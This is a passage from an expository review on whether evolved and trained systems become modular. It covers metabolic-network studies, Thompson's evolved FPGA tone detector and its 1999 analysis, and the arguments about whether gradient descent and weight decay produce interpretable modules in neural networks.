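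Takemoto (2015), in *Habitat variability does not generally promote metabolic network modularity in flies and mammals*, made this comparison for 11 species of fruit fly and 13 of the 14 mammals in the study. He measured habitat variability by the diversity of climate zones in each species' range. Metabolite networks showed no positive correlation between variability and modularity, with or without the correction for ancestry. Enzyme networks showed a few correlations. A weak positive one in mammals disappeared after the correction, and a negative one in flies seemed to come from a few outliers. A positive correlation of 0.78 in flies remained after both the ancestry correction and the check for outliers.

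Takemoto attributed the last of these to gene duplication. Fly species with a larger share of duplicated genes live in a wider range of climates, and their enzyme networks are also more modular. When he included both factors in one analysis, the share of duplicated genes predicted modularity and the range of climates added little. This is roughly what one would expect if modularity can arise as a by-product of gene duplication.

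With only 11 species in the study, a correlation has to be at least about 0.6 to be statistically significant, so a moderate effect of habitat would probably have been missed. Climate is also a doubtful stand-in for changing metabolic goals, because a fly species that occupies five climate zones may consist of populations that each stay in one, and mammals keep their body temperature nearly constant in every climate.

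In *Limitations of a metabolic network-based reverse ecology method for inferring host–pathogen interactions*, Takemoto and Aie (2017) provide a further check on the idea that living with a host is associated with low modularity. They compared 273 non-pathogenic microbes with 54 pathogens of mammals, 13 of plants and 15 of insects. After they controlled for genome size, number of genes, oxygen requirement and the numbers of nodes and links, modularity did not significantly help distinguish pathogens from non-pathogens in any of the three host groups.

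### Cause and effect

Even if a correlation between habitat and modularity held up in better data, the causation could run in the opposite direction. Zhou and Nakhleh point out that species that happen to have modular networks may adapt more easily to new conditions, and so spread into more kinds of habitat.

Controlling for network size can hide a real effect of habitat on modularity. Bacteria in a sheltered habitat lose genes they no longer need, which leaves them with smaller networks. If smaller networks are less modular, the habitat has reduced modularity by shrinking the network. In the simulations, however, modular circuits outcompeted others because they adapted faster after each change of goal. If the correlation between habitat and modularity disappears after controlling for size, that is evidence against the mechanism in the simulations, but habitat may still affect modularity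 in another way.

Samal, Wagner and Martin (2011), in *Environmental versatility promotes modularity in genome-scale metabolic networks*, avoided the uncertainties of evolutionary history by generating random networks on a computer. They asked whether networks that can sustain life in many environments tend to be modular even without selection for modularity or fast adaptation.

Their definition of a module uses the flow of material through reactions. Suppose that one reaction makes compound B at rate v₁, and that only one other reaction uses B, at rate v₂. In a steady state B neither accumulates nor runs out, so

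v₁ = v₂

and the two reactions always run at the same rate. If a third reaction also uses B, then v₁ = v₂ + v₃, and the ratio of v₁ to v₂ can vary. Samal and colleagues define a module as a largest possible set of reactions whose rates stay in fixed proportion in every steady state.

Each random network contained 831 reactions, the number in the study's model of *E. coli*, out of a pool of 2,902. The computer made one small random change after another and kept a change only if the network could still make everything a cell needs to grow. In some runs the network had to do this on a single carbon source, and in others on many different sources, up to 89. The more carbon sources a network had to support growth on, the more modules it had and the more of its reactions belonged to modules. Because every network had the same number of reactions, size cannot explain the trend.

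The extra modules were mostly close to the nutrients and included chains of four reactions that process the sugars fucose and rhamnose. A network that has to use fucose as a nutrient needs a route from fucose to the rest of metabolism, and an unbranched route counts as a module under this definition. However, adding such routes does not divide the core of the network into modules.

Samal and colleagues considered their finding fully consistent with the earlier surveys, in which generalist bacteria were more modular than specialists. It is, but it also offers another explanation for the surveys' results. Their networks had to be able to cope with every environment at all times, and the goals never alternated. A species that lives in many habitats could therefore be modular just because most networks that can cope with many environments are modular. A survey of living species could not be used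 to distinguish this explanation from selection for rapid adaptation.

The real *E. coli* network had more reactions in modules than about 97% of the random networks that could support growth on all 89 carbon sources. It had unusually large modules, but a typical number of them. *E. coli* may just be more versatile than the random networks, because it can also use various nitrogen and sulphur sources that the simulations ignored. Past selection for adaptability could also explain the difference, and Samal and colleagues could not choose between the two explanations.

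### Do the modules match functions?

Parter and colleagues reported that the modules in bacteria from variable habitats usually corresponded to one type of metabolic function, while those in bacteria from constant habitats usually mixed different types. That would support explaining at least *E. coli* component by component. But Zhou and Nakhleh found that most of *E. coli*'s known biochemical pathways were scattered over several modules, and that no pathway matched a module one to one.

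The two findings differ partly because the studies used different tests. Parter and colleagues used broad categories, such as amino acid production, and counted a module as functional if one category was clearly over-represented in it. A module could pass that test while containing parts of several amino acid pathways but no complete pathway. Zhou and Nakhleh also found that genes in the same module have more similar functions than genes picked at random. A module found from the wiring therefore gives some indication of what its parts do, but it is a poor guide to the boundaries between functions.

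Among the species that Zhou and Nakhleh compared, networks with nearly the same modularity (Q) also often split into different groups of enzymes, and only close relatives reliably split in the same way. The fact that two bacteria have the same Q is therefore no reason to think that an explanation of one will carry over to the other.

The modules that Samal and colleagues defined by flow did better. In half of *E. coli*'s 100 modules, every reaction belonged to a single known pathway, compared with 74% of modules in the random networks. Their method also keeps compounds such as ATP, which the studies based on Q usually remove beforehand. Removing ATP makes the groups in the wiring visible, but two pathways in separate groups may still compete for the same ATP.

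## Taking apart an evolved circuit: Thompson's tone detector

Biologists have to work out metabolic networks from incomplete data, and they can't see how the networks evolved. An evolved electronic circuit is much easier to study, because the experimenter has the complete design and all its ancestors and can switch off any part. The best-known example is a circuit that tells two audio tones apart, which Adrian Thompson described in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997). In 1999 he and Paul Layzell published an analysis of how it works.

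### Evolution on a real chip

The circuit ran on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuitry the user can change by loading bits into its memory. Thompson's chip had a 64 by 64 grid of cells. Each cell could compute a simple logic function of signals from its four neighbours and pass signals straight through. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the grid, with one input and one output in fixed positions. Each cell needed 18 bits, so a whole circuit was described by a string of 1,800 bits, of which there were about 10^542 possibilities.

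The circuit had to output a steady 5 volts for one tone and a steady 0 volts for the other. The tones were square waves, which jump between high and low, at 1 kHz and 10 kHz. The task would be trivial with a clock to time the waves, or with external resistors and capacitors to filter them, but the circuit had neither, and many people thought the task was impossible. The input stays high for about 500 microseconds at a time in the slower tone and 50 in the faster one. A signal crosses a cell in under 5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), so even a chain of all 100 cells would delay it by less than half a microsecond.

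A genetic algorithm started from 50 random strings and tested every circuit on the chip itself. Each test consisted of five half-second bursts of each tone, in random order, while an integrator added up the output voltage over each burst. The score was proportional to

| k₁V₁ − k₂V₁₀ |

where V₁ is the average reading for the 1 kHz bursts and V₁₀ the average for the 10 kHz bursts. Because only the size of the difference counted, either tone could be the one that gave 5 volts. The constants k₁ and k₂ differed by less than 1%. Thompson chose them so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero. With equal constants, small measurement effects gave such circuits a positive score, and the population never got past them. An earlier scoring method, which checked only whether the output counted as high or low, had also failed. It gave no credit for small improvements.

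The best circuit in each generation survived unchanged. The other 49 places went to offspring, and fitter circuits were more likely to be parents. Each offspring had 2.7 mutations on average. Testing each circuit took five seconds, so the run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

None of the first 50 circuits could do the task, and the best gave 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220 the best circuit was mostly copying its input. By generation 1,100 it gave an almost steady 5 volts for the 1 kHz tone but still copied the other tone. It then lost this behaviour, and for more than a thousand generations the output showed waveforms that Thompson thought would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The population had already converged on closely related designs before its fitness began to rise, so most of the progress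 came from modifying one lineage, much as in Jacob's account of tinkering.

The strange waveforms were possible because a logic gate is an amplifier. It amplifies so strongly that its output normally ends up fully high or fully low, and designers treat those two states as 1 and 0. Each gate needs time to settle before its inputs change, which designers usually ensure with a clock. Thompson did not require this settling time, so the circuits could use intermediate voltages and exact delays.

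Thompson argued that human designers have to break a system into parts that they can understand individually and restrict how those parts interact. *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* (Thompson, Harvey and Husbands, 1996) describes artificial evolution as free of many of the simplifying constraints that make design manageable for people. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that the evolved circuit took up much less silicon than a human design would, but admitted that a brilliant designer might prove him wrong.

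The final circuit had many feedback paths and no obvious modules in its wiring. Thompson called this unsurprising, because nothing in the way the bits encoded the circuit favoured modularity. The other conditions did not favour it either, since the goal never changed, connections carried no penalty, and the circuit had a single job, with one input and one output. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that evolved systems generally lack modules. It is more useful as a test of how much investigators can explain about a system that evolved without pressure towards modularity.

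### Finding the cells that matter

Thompson began by tracing every path through the wires and cells that could reach the output, and he removed everything else from the diagram. This left about half of the cells and wires. Nobody knew exactly how the cells would behave in feedback loops without a clock, so he cautiously assumed that every input to a cell could affect its output, even where the cell's logic function implied that it could not.

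A path to the output shows only that a cell might matter. To find out which cells mattered, Thompson wrote a program that picked a cell at random, clamped its output to 0 or 1, and measured the circuit's fitness again. If fitness fell, the program removed the clamp. Otherwise it left the clamp in place and tried another cell, building up the largest set of cells that could be clamped without lowering fitness.

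Some cells in the top-left corner each had too small an effect for the program to measure, but clamping all of them did obvious damage. Suppose a test can detect only losses above 1%, and each of ten cells contributes 0.5%. A program that clamps them one after another will detect no loss at any step, but performance will fall by 5% in total. Thompson had to settle these cases by hand, watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time in case a new clamp caused occasional spikes.

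The final circuit had 32 cells. Some of them, shaded grey in Thompson's diagram, had no connected path to the output. Clamping a grey cell in the top-left corner had a small effect, such as unwanted pulses or a short delay before the output changed. Clamping the function of another, at the bottom right, severely damaged the circuit, even though the function's result was not routed anywhere. The clamp did not affect two active signals that also passed through that cell. Thompson suspected that the grey cells affected their immediate neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

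The wiring diagram therefore omitted some interactions that mattered, and a modularity score calculated from it would have missed them. Thompson found the grey cells by clamping before he knew what they did, but only because he tested cells that the diagram implied were irrelevant.

### Changes of temperature and position

The circuit also responded sensibly to tones not used during its evolution. Its output was a steady 5 volts for every frequency tested above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for those below 1.6 kHz. At frequencies in between, it switched rapidly between 0 and 5 volts, spending more time at 5 volts as the frequency rose.

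Warming or cooling the chip shifted the frequencies at which the output switched, but the two tones were far enough from those frequencies that small shifts caused no errors. The circuit worked perfectly across the range of about 10 °C over which the chip's temperature had varied during evolution. Larger changes caused brief errors. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time. When he cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, similar errors affected the 1 kHz tone. He did not find this surprising, since the circuit's only time reference was the physical properties of its components, which depend on temperature.

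He then loaded the final population onto a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, or about seven hours of testing, evolution had restored perfect performance. When Thompson moved this new population back to the original region, its best circuit also lost fitness, but another one worked perfectly.

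These results show that the circuit depended on fine details of the silicon, but suggest that most of its organisation did not. If all of it had relied on the quirks of particular transistors, moving it would probably have reduced its performance by far more than 7%. The circuit's sensitivity also reflects how Thompson tested it, since he scored every circuit in the run in one place on one chip. He later let the final population continue to evolve on five chips held at the limits of an allowed range of conditions, including temperature and supply voltage. Some robustness evolved in four cases out of five.

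### What the circuit does during a pulse

For the 1999 analysis, Thompson and Layzell drew on methods that they thought sometimes had more in common with neuroscience than with electronics. An investigator can vary the input, temperature or supply voltage, replace parts, and measure internal signals, though a probe may disturb what it measures. Power consumption and radio emissions indirectly indicate activity inside the chip. Mathematical analysis or simulation may be feasible for parts of a circuit even if the whole is intractable, and rebuilding the circuit from other components shows which physical properties it needs. The circuit's ancestors and its relatives in the final population may show the basic mechanism more clearly than the finished version.

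They warned that an evolved system might not divide into subsystems with separate roles, so they asked narrower questions, above all whether the circuit could be trusted to keep working.

They first treated every cell as an ordinary logic gate, although they knew that this might be wrong, and redrew the circuit as a logic diagram. They divided the diagram into three parts, A, B and C, all of which contain feedback. In many of the gates, one input can determine the output by itself. For example, an AND gate with a 0 on one input outputs 0 whatever the other input is. Whenever the tone is high, a cascade of such gates breaks every feedback loop in A and B. Within 20 nanoseconds, all the gates in A and B settle to fixed values and stay there until the tone goes low.

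Part C produces the output and contains a multiplexer, a switch that passes on one of two signals. While B is still, the multiplexer selects its own earlier output, which has passed through an even number of inversions and so comes back unchanged. The loop can therefore hold its value, like a one-bit memory.

Thompson and Layzell then found that the output changed only just after the tone went from high to low. A single pulse was enough to set the output, which went to 5 volts after a 50-microsecond pulse and to 0 after a 500-microsecond pulse. The response was determined within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse. The length of the low stretches between pulses made no difference, provided they lasted at least 200 nanoseconds. So the circuit measures how long the input stays high rather than frequency as such, and this was enough to earn a near-perfect score.

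This was very hard to reconcile with the logic diagram. The gates in A and B settle in the first 20 nanoseconds, which is 0.04% of even the shorter pulse. C appeared to be still as well. The circuit somehow responds to the length of a pulse during which, as far as anyone could tell, none of its gates were doing anything. Thompson and Layzell found this difficult to believe and checked it in several ways:

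| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Measuring power consumption, which rises when signals switch | It fell to its resting level during the pulse |
| Routing internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time | At least one signal from every feedback loop was still during the pulse |
| Building a detector for very brief spikes out of two cells | It found none in any loop |
| Simulating the circuit with many different delays and stray capacitances | The simulation never told the tones apart, but it also settled within tens of nanoseconds |
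| Rebuilding the circuit from separate chips with similar relative delays | It never worked properly, and it was also still during the pulse |

Some probes changed the circuit's behaviour or stopped it working, so the second check relies on signals recorded while the circuit was still distinguishing pulses.

Thompson and Layzell traced the final circuit's ancestry back to the first circuit that responded to frequency at all. Its output stayed low during a pulse and then oscillated at one of two rates, depending on how long the pulse had lasted. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate, even though the two circuits had identical logic diagrams. The mutations between them had altered such things as where a cell took an input that its function did not use, so the change that first gave the lineage its ability was not visible in the logic diagram.

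The same kind of oscillation occurs inside part A of the final circuit. When a pulse ends, the loops in A can run again, and how they start to oscillate depends on the pulse's length. B and C use the difference in the first 100 nanoseconds or so of oscillation to produce a steady output. C then holds that output while the rest of the circuit continues to oscillate. Thompson and Layzell understood this stage well enough to reproduce it in simulation.

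It also showed that the grey cells fine-tune the circuit's timing. The delays on the connections from A to B and C were crucial, and every grey cell lies on or right next to the path of these signals. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the grey cells on the chip.

What remained unexplained was how the length of the pulse affects the starting state of part A. Thompson and Layzell ruled out hidden circuit activity, heating of the chip by its own current, and metastability, in which a gate hovers for a time between its two states. Their guess was a parasitic capacitance, an unintended capacity of the chip's materials to store charge, which slowly fills or empties during the pulse. If such a capacitance charges with a time constant τ, the fraction of its final charge that it has after time t is

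1 − e^(−t/τ)

With a τ of 100 microseconds, chosen only for illustration, the capacitance would be 39% charged after the short pulse and 99% charged after the long one. That difference would be large enough to start the loops in different states. The temperature tests fit this idea, since the hot chip sometimes responded to short pulses as if they were long, as it would if the hidden process ran faster when warm. But nobody located the capacitance, and Thompson and Layzell did not consider the question settled.

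### How much did the analysis explain?

Popular accounts tend to present the circuit as a mystery. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a widely read collection of anecdotes, reports that the circuit got worse when Thompson disabled elements that seemed to be disconnected. It attributes this to "some type of subtle electromagnetic coupling" and does not mention the later analysis. Thompson had suggested coupling in 1997, but only as one possibility. Coupling may still be how the grey cells alter the delays, since the 1999 work established what the cells do but not the physics behind it. The collection also says the circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory, which makes a 10-degree range sound narrower than it is.

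The case for pessimism does not depend on these exaggerations. A complete logic diagram of 32 cells was not enough to predict that the circuit would work, and neither a simulation nor a physical copy reproduced its behaviour. The division into A, B and C is also less clean than it looks. C can hold the output on its own most of the time, but just after a pulse its behaviour depends on fast interactions with both A and B. That is when the circuit sets its output, so the three parts are least separate at the moment that most needs explaining. Thompson and Layzell concluded that it is not always possible to identify the parts of an evolved system and name their functions.

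Even so, Thompson and Layzell identified what the circuit measures, when it determines its output, how it holds that output and what the grey cells contribute. They could also answer their original practical question, which was whether the circuit might suddenly change its behaviour after running normally for a long time, as some systems do. Brief fitness tests would never reveal such a fault. Every high half of the wave forces the logic back into a stable state, so a small disturbance has little chance to build up from one cycle to the next. They therefore judged long-term faults highly unlikely, without needing to know how the timing worked.

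The investigators could not explain one part of the circuit because the logic diagram left out some property of the silicon that mattered, not because the part involved too many interactions. This obstacle differs from the tangled wiring that earlier simulations produced under fixed goals, and it should matter much less for a neural network in software, whose behaviour follows entirely from numbers that an investigator can read. The missing clamping effects in the top-left corner are a more general warning, since testing parts one at a time can miss many small contributions in any kind of system.

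*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts another case of missing components, from Layzell's work with Jon Bird. Bird and Layzell wanted to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, and they deliberately left out the capacitors that would normally set its rhythm. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial, instead of generating its own signal. The radio signals were stable enough over the 2-millisecond sampling period to score well.

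Studying the transistors alone could not have explained that output, because its source was outside the circuit. The difficulty was deciding where the system ended. Once Bird and Layzell included the computers, they could explain the output in terms of familiar components: a transmitter, an aerial and an amplifier.

### Experiments on modern chips

Other groups have found the same dependence on physical details. A Bell Labs study, *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), reported that the frequencies of its evolved oscillators varied with temperature and with the particular piece of silicon. Soon afterwards, this kind of research became much harder because the manufacturer, Xilinx, discontinued Thompson's type of chip, and later FPGAs came without public documentation of what each configuration bit does. Work resumed after hobbyists and researchers deciphered the configuration format of another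 chip, the Lattice iCE40.

In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) used this chip to evolve two simpler circuits without a clock. One maximised the variation in its output voltage, and the other produced pulses at a set frequency. They were still working on the tone detector at the time. Their open-source software, *BitstreamEvolution*, lets others run similar experiments.

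They also compared how well a hand-made and an evolved design worked on different chips of the same model. The hand-made design, a simple ring of cells that each passed a signal to the next, ran at between 9.4 and 9.9 MHz on four chips, a spread of about 6%. The evolved pulse generator produced no output on two of three other chips and ran at a completely different frequency on the third. Heating its original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output failed, though normal behaviour returned when the chip cooled. The pulse generator was far more fragile than Thompson's tone detector was when he moved it, but he moved it within one chip, and the tasks also differ.

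*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) fully replicated the tone detector, also on the iCE40. Its method allowed over 130 times as many reconfigurations per second as earlier approaches. The replication shows that evolving such a circuit did not depend on some peculiarity of Thompson's discontinued chip. Determining whether the new circuit times pulses in the same way would take another analysis like the one in 1999.

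More recent work deliberately uses the physics of unclocked circuits. Norman-Tenazas, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits*, wired 100 logic elements together at random and evolved only the function each element computed. They chose evolution because they could not apply gradient descent to these circuits. On a heavily reduced version of a standard set of handwritten digits, accuracy rose to almost 60% after 10,000 generations. Before evolution it was about 31%, even with a separately trained classifier reading the outputs. An ordinary neural network could reach about 87% on the same reduced images.

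In another task, the circuit received a stream of bits and had to repeat each one three steps later. It reached 100% accuracy in under 250 generations without any dedicated memory, relying on the hardware's capacitance and the time signals take to travel through it. Each bit lasted 0.16 microseconds, so even the group's longest delays, of seven or eight steps, were little more than one microsecond. Thompson's circuit, by contrast, has to distinguish a 50-microsecond pulse from a 500-microsecond one, with no detectable activity in its gates that could measure the time.

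## Whether gradient descent should be expected to build modules

Most of the evidence so far concerns evolution, and applying it to networks trained by gradient descent requires further premises. The first is that training, like natural selection, keeps whatever works better. The second is that the world behind the training data has largely independent parts, so the same subproblems recur throughout the data. The argument then holds that varied data act on a network much as modularly varying goals acted on Kashtan and Alon's circuits, that training therefore arrives at a design whose parts match the subproblems, and that an investigator can find those parts. It is reasonable to accept that training is a kind of selection and that the world has parts, but the rest of the argument is less secure.

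### The claim that systems mirror their environment

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made the broadest version of the argument in his essay *Evolution of Modularity*, which concludes that "modularity in the system evolves to match modularity in the environment". On this view, animals have separate lungs and digestive tracts because the demands on them vary separately. A new habitat, for example, may offer an animal different food without changing how it has to breathe. Wentworth had seen no quantitative evidence that natural goals vary in this way, but thought qualitative examples were easy to find. He later extended the claim to machine learning, and expected trained networks to have a modular structure that people could interpret if they knew the environment.

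Wentworth also proposed looking for "selection theorems", which state what internal structure a system will have if natural selection, training or market competition has favoured it in some broad class of environments. In one existing example, gamblers repeatedly stake part of their money. In the long run, the richest will almost certainly be those who bet as though maximising the expected logarithm of their wealth, a rule called the Kelly criterion. If only the richest gamblers stay in the game, those who remain will bet this way, whether or not they know the rule.

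In 2022 McDougall, Bushnaq and Avery began looking for selection theorems about modularity at AI Safety Camp, a programme for small research teams, with Wentworth as their mentor. Their series of posts, *Selection Theorems*, covers how to measure modularity and which factors select for it in learned systems. They hoped eventually to prove a theorem specifying exactly when modularity arises in any system.

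They first had to define a modular change of goal. They proposed that two goals differ modularly if one network does well on the first goal, another does well on the second, and the two networks have the same weights except inside a single module. This definition turned out to be too loose. If a task needs only a tenth of a large network's weights, one can call that tenth a module, change it completely for the new goal and leave the idle weights alone. Almost any two goals would then differ modularly.

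They argued that such changes favour modules because modules make the search smaller. If one module holds a tenth of the weights and only that module has to change, the search has a tenth as many dimensions. But some tangled network may need even less change for one specific switch, and repeating that switch would favour that network. The team came to suspect this after failing to reproduce Kashtan and Alon's result for neural networks. They suggested drawing each new goal at random from a large set with the same subproblems, so that no network could become tuned to a single switch. At that stage they had arguments and a list of experiments but had not proved a theorem.

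Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, has since proved several selection theorems, one of which concerns modularity. An agent remembers something about its history and bets on what will happen next. Its regret, δ, is the average fraction by which its chance of winning falls short of the best possible. Suppose that the bets come in blocks, and that block i makes up a share p_i of them. Draw two histories and a bet from block i at random. Let q_i be the probability that the agent's memory does not distinguish the two histories even though the right bet is clearly different after each. "Clearly" means that the right choice wins with a probability of at least ½ + γ. Nayebi proves that

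q_i ≤ 2δ / (p_i c), where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ)

If γ is 0.25, regret is 1% and there are two equal blocks, q_i is at most 6%. For a block that makes up 1% of the bets, the limit is 3, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. A capable agent therefore has to remember what matters for each common kind of task, but may neglect rare ones.

Nayebi calls this informational modularity. It constrains what the agent remembers, but not how it stores that information. Suppose one block of bets depends on a number a and another on a number b. Two neurons that hold a + b and a − b preserve both numbers, since half their sum is a and half their difference is b. But each neuron mixes the two numbers, so neither is specific to one block, and the theorem does not show that a capable agent has separate parts.

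### Whether varied data act as changing goals

Kashtan and Alon's populations had time to adapt to each goal before it changed. Standard training usually mixes different kinds of examples in small random batches. If examples of kind i make up a share p_i of the data and have an average error E_i, the overall error is

E = Σ p_i E_i

Training on mixed data has one fixed goal, to reduce the average error E, because each random batch gives a noisy estimate of the gradient of E.

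A network with a single weight w shows how much the timing matters. Suppose the error is ½(w − 1)² under goal 1 and ½(w + 1)² under goal 2, so the best weights are 1 and −1. If the goals alternate at every step and the learning rate is 0.01, w settles within about 0.005 of zero, which fits neither goal well. If each goal lasts for 1,000 steps, w moves almost all the way to the current goal's best weight in each phase. Only these long phases resemble the conditions in which the circuits evolved.

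Large networks can avoid such a compromise because the input usually indicates which task applies. For instance, the same weights can handle both French and English because the language is clear from the text. This is closer to Kashtan and colleagues' linear model, in which one matrix could satisfy both goals and presenting the goals together would have produced the same modular result. A fixed goal can therefore produce modules if only a modular design meets all its requirements.

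But the main weakness of the argument from evolution is that a network with several layers can usually meet the same demands with many different internal arrangements. Training data constrain what the network computes, but not which arrangement it uses. More varied data would not have removed the tangled interactions in Friedlander and colleagues' two-layer example, because that system already gave the right output for every input.

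In the circuit experiments, changing goals closed the gap by favouring designs that could adapt quickly. Ordinary training does not score a network on how easily it could learn something else. (Some methods, known as meta-learning, do score networks after a few steps of adaptation, so the argument fits them better.)

Fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing network further on a narrower task, comes closer to switching goals, because the network has time to adapt. But developers usually fine-tune in a few stages, without returning to earlier goals dozens of times. They also typically adapt only one network, so there are no faster-adapting networks to replace it. Modularity does not always require such competition, since alternating goals kept a single matrix modular in the linear model, but those goals returned before the modularity could decay.

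### Wiring costs and weight decay

Penalizing connections produced modules in simulated evolution even under a fixed goal, but standard training does not penalize a network for having more or longer connections. A dense layer that connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others has a million weights, and the computer normally multiplies by all of them, including any that are zero. The units have no physical positions, so no connection is longer than another. Researchers can add a suitable penalty, as in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026), *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) and *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), but the results do not show what training does without one.

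Developers do often use weight decay, which in its basic form adds a small multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the error. This resembles a connection cost, but it does not by itself favour separate neurons. Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, which has to copy each input to the matching output. The matrix W turns the inputs into hidden activity, and V turns that activity into outputs. The obvious solution gives each input its own hidden unit:

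W = [1, 0; 0, 1] and V = [1, 0; 0, 1]

Another solution rotates the hidden activity by 45 degrees and then rotates it back:

W = [0.71, −0.71; 0.71, 0.71] and V = [0.71, 0.71; −0.71, 0.71]

Both networks copy the inputs perfectly, but in the rotated one both hidden units respond to both inputs.

| | Separate units | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero connections | 4 | 8 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 4 | 5.7 |
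| Sum of squared weights | 4 | 4 |

Weight decay penalises the two solutions equally, as it would a rotation by any other angle. Rotation does not change the length of any column of W, and the sum of the squared weights is the sum of the squared column lengths. A penalty on absolute values would favour the separate units. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) points out the same difference between the two penalties.

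Weight decay does rule out some tangled solutions. The squared weights in Friedlander and colleagues' tangled example add up to 14, compared with 4 for the separate solution. But weight decay can also work against modules. The penalty that reduced modularity in Kashtan and colleagues' linear model was a form of weight decay.

The training algorithm can also treat rotated solutions differently. Singh (2026) shows in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that under plain gradient descent, starting from a rotated copy of a network rotates the whole course of training with it. Adam, a widely used variant, scales each weight's step by that weight's recent gradients, so at first all the weights move by about the same amount. If the downhill direction for two weights is (3, 1), Adam's first step is along (1, 1). In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the downhill direction is (1.4, 2.8)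 and Adam again steps along (1, 1), which in the original coordinates is the direction (1.4, 0) rather than (1, 1).

Singh also trained copies of a transformer (the type of network behind most large language models) that differed only by hidden rotations. Under Adam, the copies diverged from the first step. Adam is sensitive to individual weights, but that does not amount to a preference for modules. In Singh's tests, Adam tended to find solutions that used more independent directions than those gradient descent found.

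Rotations can change the network's output once the hidden units are non-linear. Many networks use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. In the rotated network, the inputs (0, 1) produce hidden activity of (−0.71, 0.71). A ReLU turns this into (0, 0.71), and the output becomes (0.5, 0.5) instead of (0, 1). The network with separate units still copies these inputs correctly. It therefore matters which individual neurons carry which information.

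Non-negative activity and a penalty on squared activity do not always favour separate neurons. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) explains why neurons that cannot have negative activity may each come to represent a single factor. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact conditions under which this happens in a simple linear network with both constraints. Take two uncorrelated variables that each range from −1 to 1 and average zero. A neuron that follows one variable needs a constant offset of 1 to stay non-negative, so two separate neurons have squared offsets that add up to 2. A neuron that follows the sum of the variables needs an offset of 2 if both can be −1 at once. Its squared offset is 4, so separate neurons incur a smaller penalty. But if the sum never falls below −1,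 an offset of 1 is enough, and mixing the variables incurs the smaller penalty.

Whether the best design is modular therefore depends on which extreme combinations occur in the data, and removing a single data point can change the answer. In Dorrell and colleagues' theory, the result comes from the activity penalty, and the strength of the weight penalty makes no difference. Ordinary training often includes weight decay but less often penalises activity, so the theory does not apply to a network just because it has ReLU units and weight decay.

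### Changing all the weights at once

A mutation usually changes one or a few things. In a tangled system, a mutation that helps with one job may harm another, and a second mutation is then needed to repair the damage. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together, so it can make a change and compensate for its side effects in the same step. Kashtan and Alon's modular circuit could switch goals by rewiring two of its 22 gate inputs. Needing so few changes is a large advantage if changes arise one at a time, but a much smaller one if all 22 inputs can change at once.

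Altenberg (2005), in *Modularity in Evolution*, argues more generally that the benefits biologists credit to modularity come from an alignment between the variation available to an organism and the changes that selection favours. Mutations that lengthen an animal's front and hind legs separately help if selection favours longer hind legs alone. If selection favours longer front and hind legs, an animal whose legs lengthen together may adapt faster, although it is less modular. Modularity can make alignment easier, but does not guarantee it.

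Gradient descent gets much of this alignment without modules. Every weight can change slightly in either direction, and the algorithm calculates which combination of small changes reduces the error fastest. So one of the main benefits of modules in evolution is weaker in training.

Interactions between weights can still slow gradient descent, because it calculates each change as if the other weights were staying still. Suppose that 100 weights have to add up to 1, and the error is half the squared difference between their sum and 1. If each weight moved far enough to close the gap alone, the total change would be 100 times too large. The learning rate has to stay below 0.02 to prevent the error from growing, whereas the limit for a single weight would be 2. Gradient descent may therefore learn weakly interacting designs faster and reach them first. McDougall, Bushnaq and Avery considered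 a related possibility, that in very large networks an optimiser cannot handle all the interactions and finds only solutions that set many of them to zero. If so, modularity should increase with network size.

Hordijk and Altenberg (2019) distinguish how a genome generates an organism from how changes in the genome change the organism. The two are connected because development determines which variations are possible. But an argument that modules make a system easier to change does not directly show that they make it easier to explain. A network could be easy to retrain because the training algorithm coordinates millions of small changes, even if no part of the network has a distinct function.

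### Spare capacity

Selection for small size quickly destroyed the modularity of Kashtan and Alon's circuits. Training does not normally reward large neural networks for using fewer units, so they can keep separate machinery for separate tasks even when sharing would save units. But they can also keep duplicate parts, which make ablation less informative.

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that spare parameters may lead training to favour modules. They start from singular learning theory, which predicts that training favours solutions with many nearby weight settings that work equally well. One can often change some of a network's weights without affecting its output. Two such changes can be made together if they are in separate modules, but in a tangled network one may rule out the other, so a modular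 network may have more of these equally good settings.

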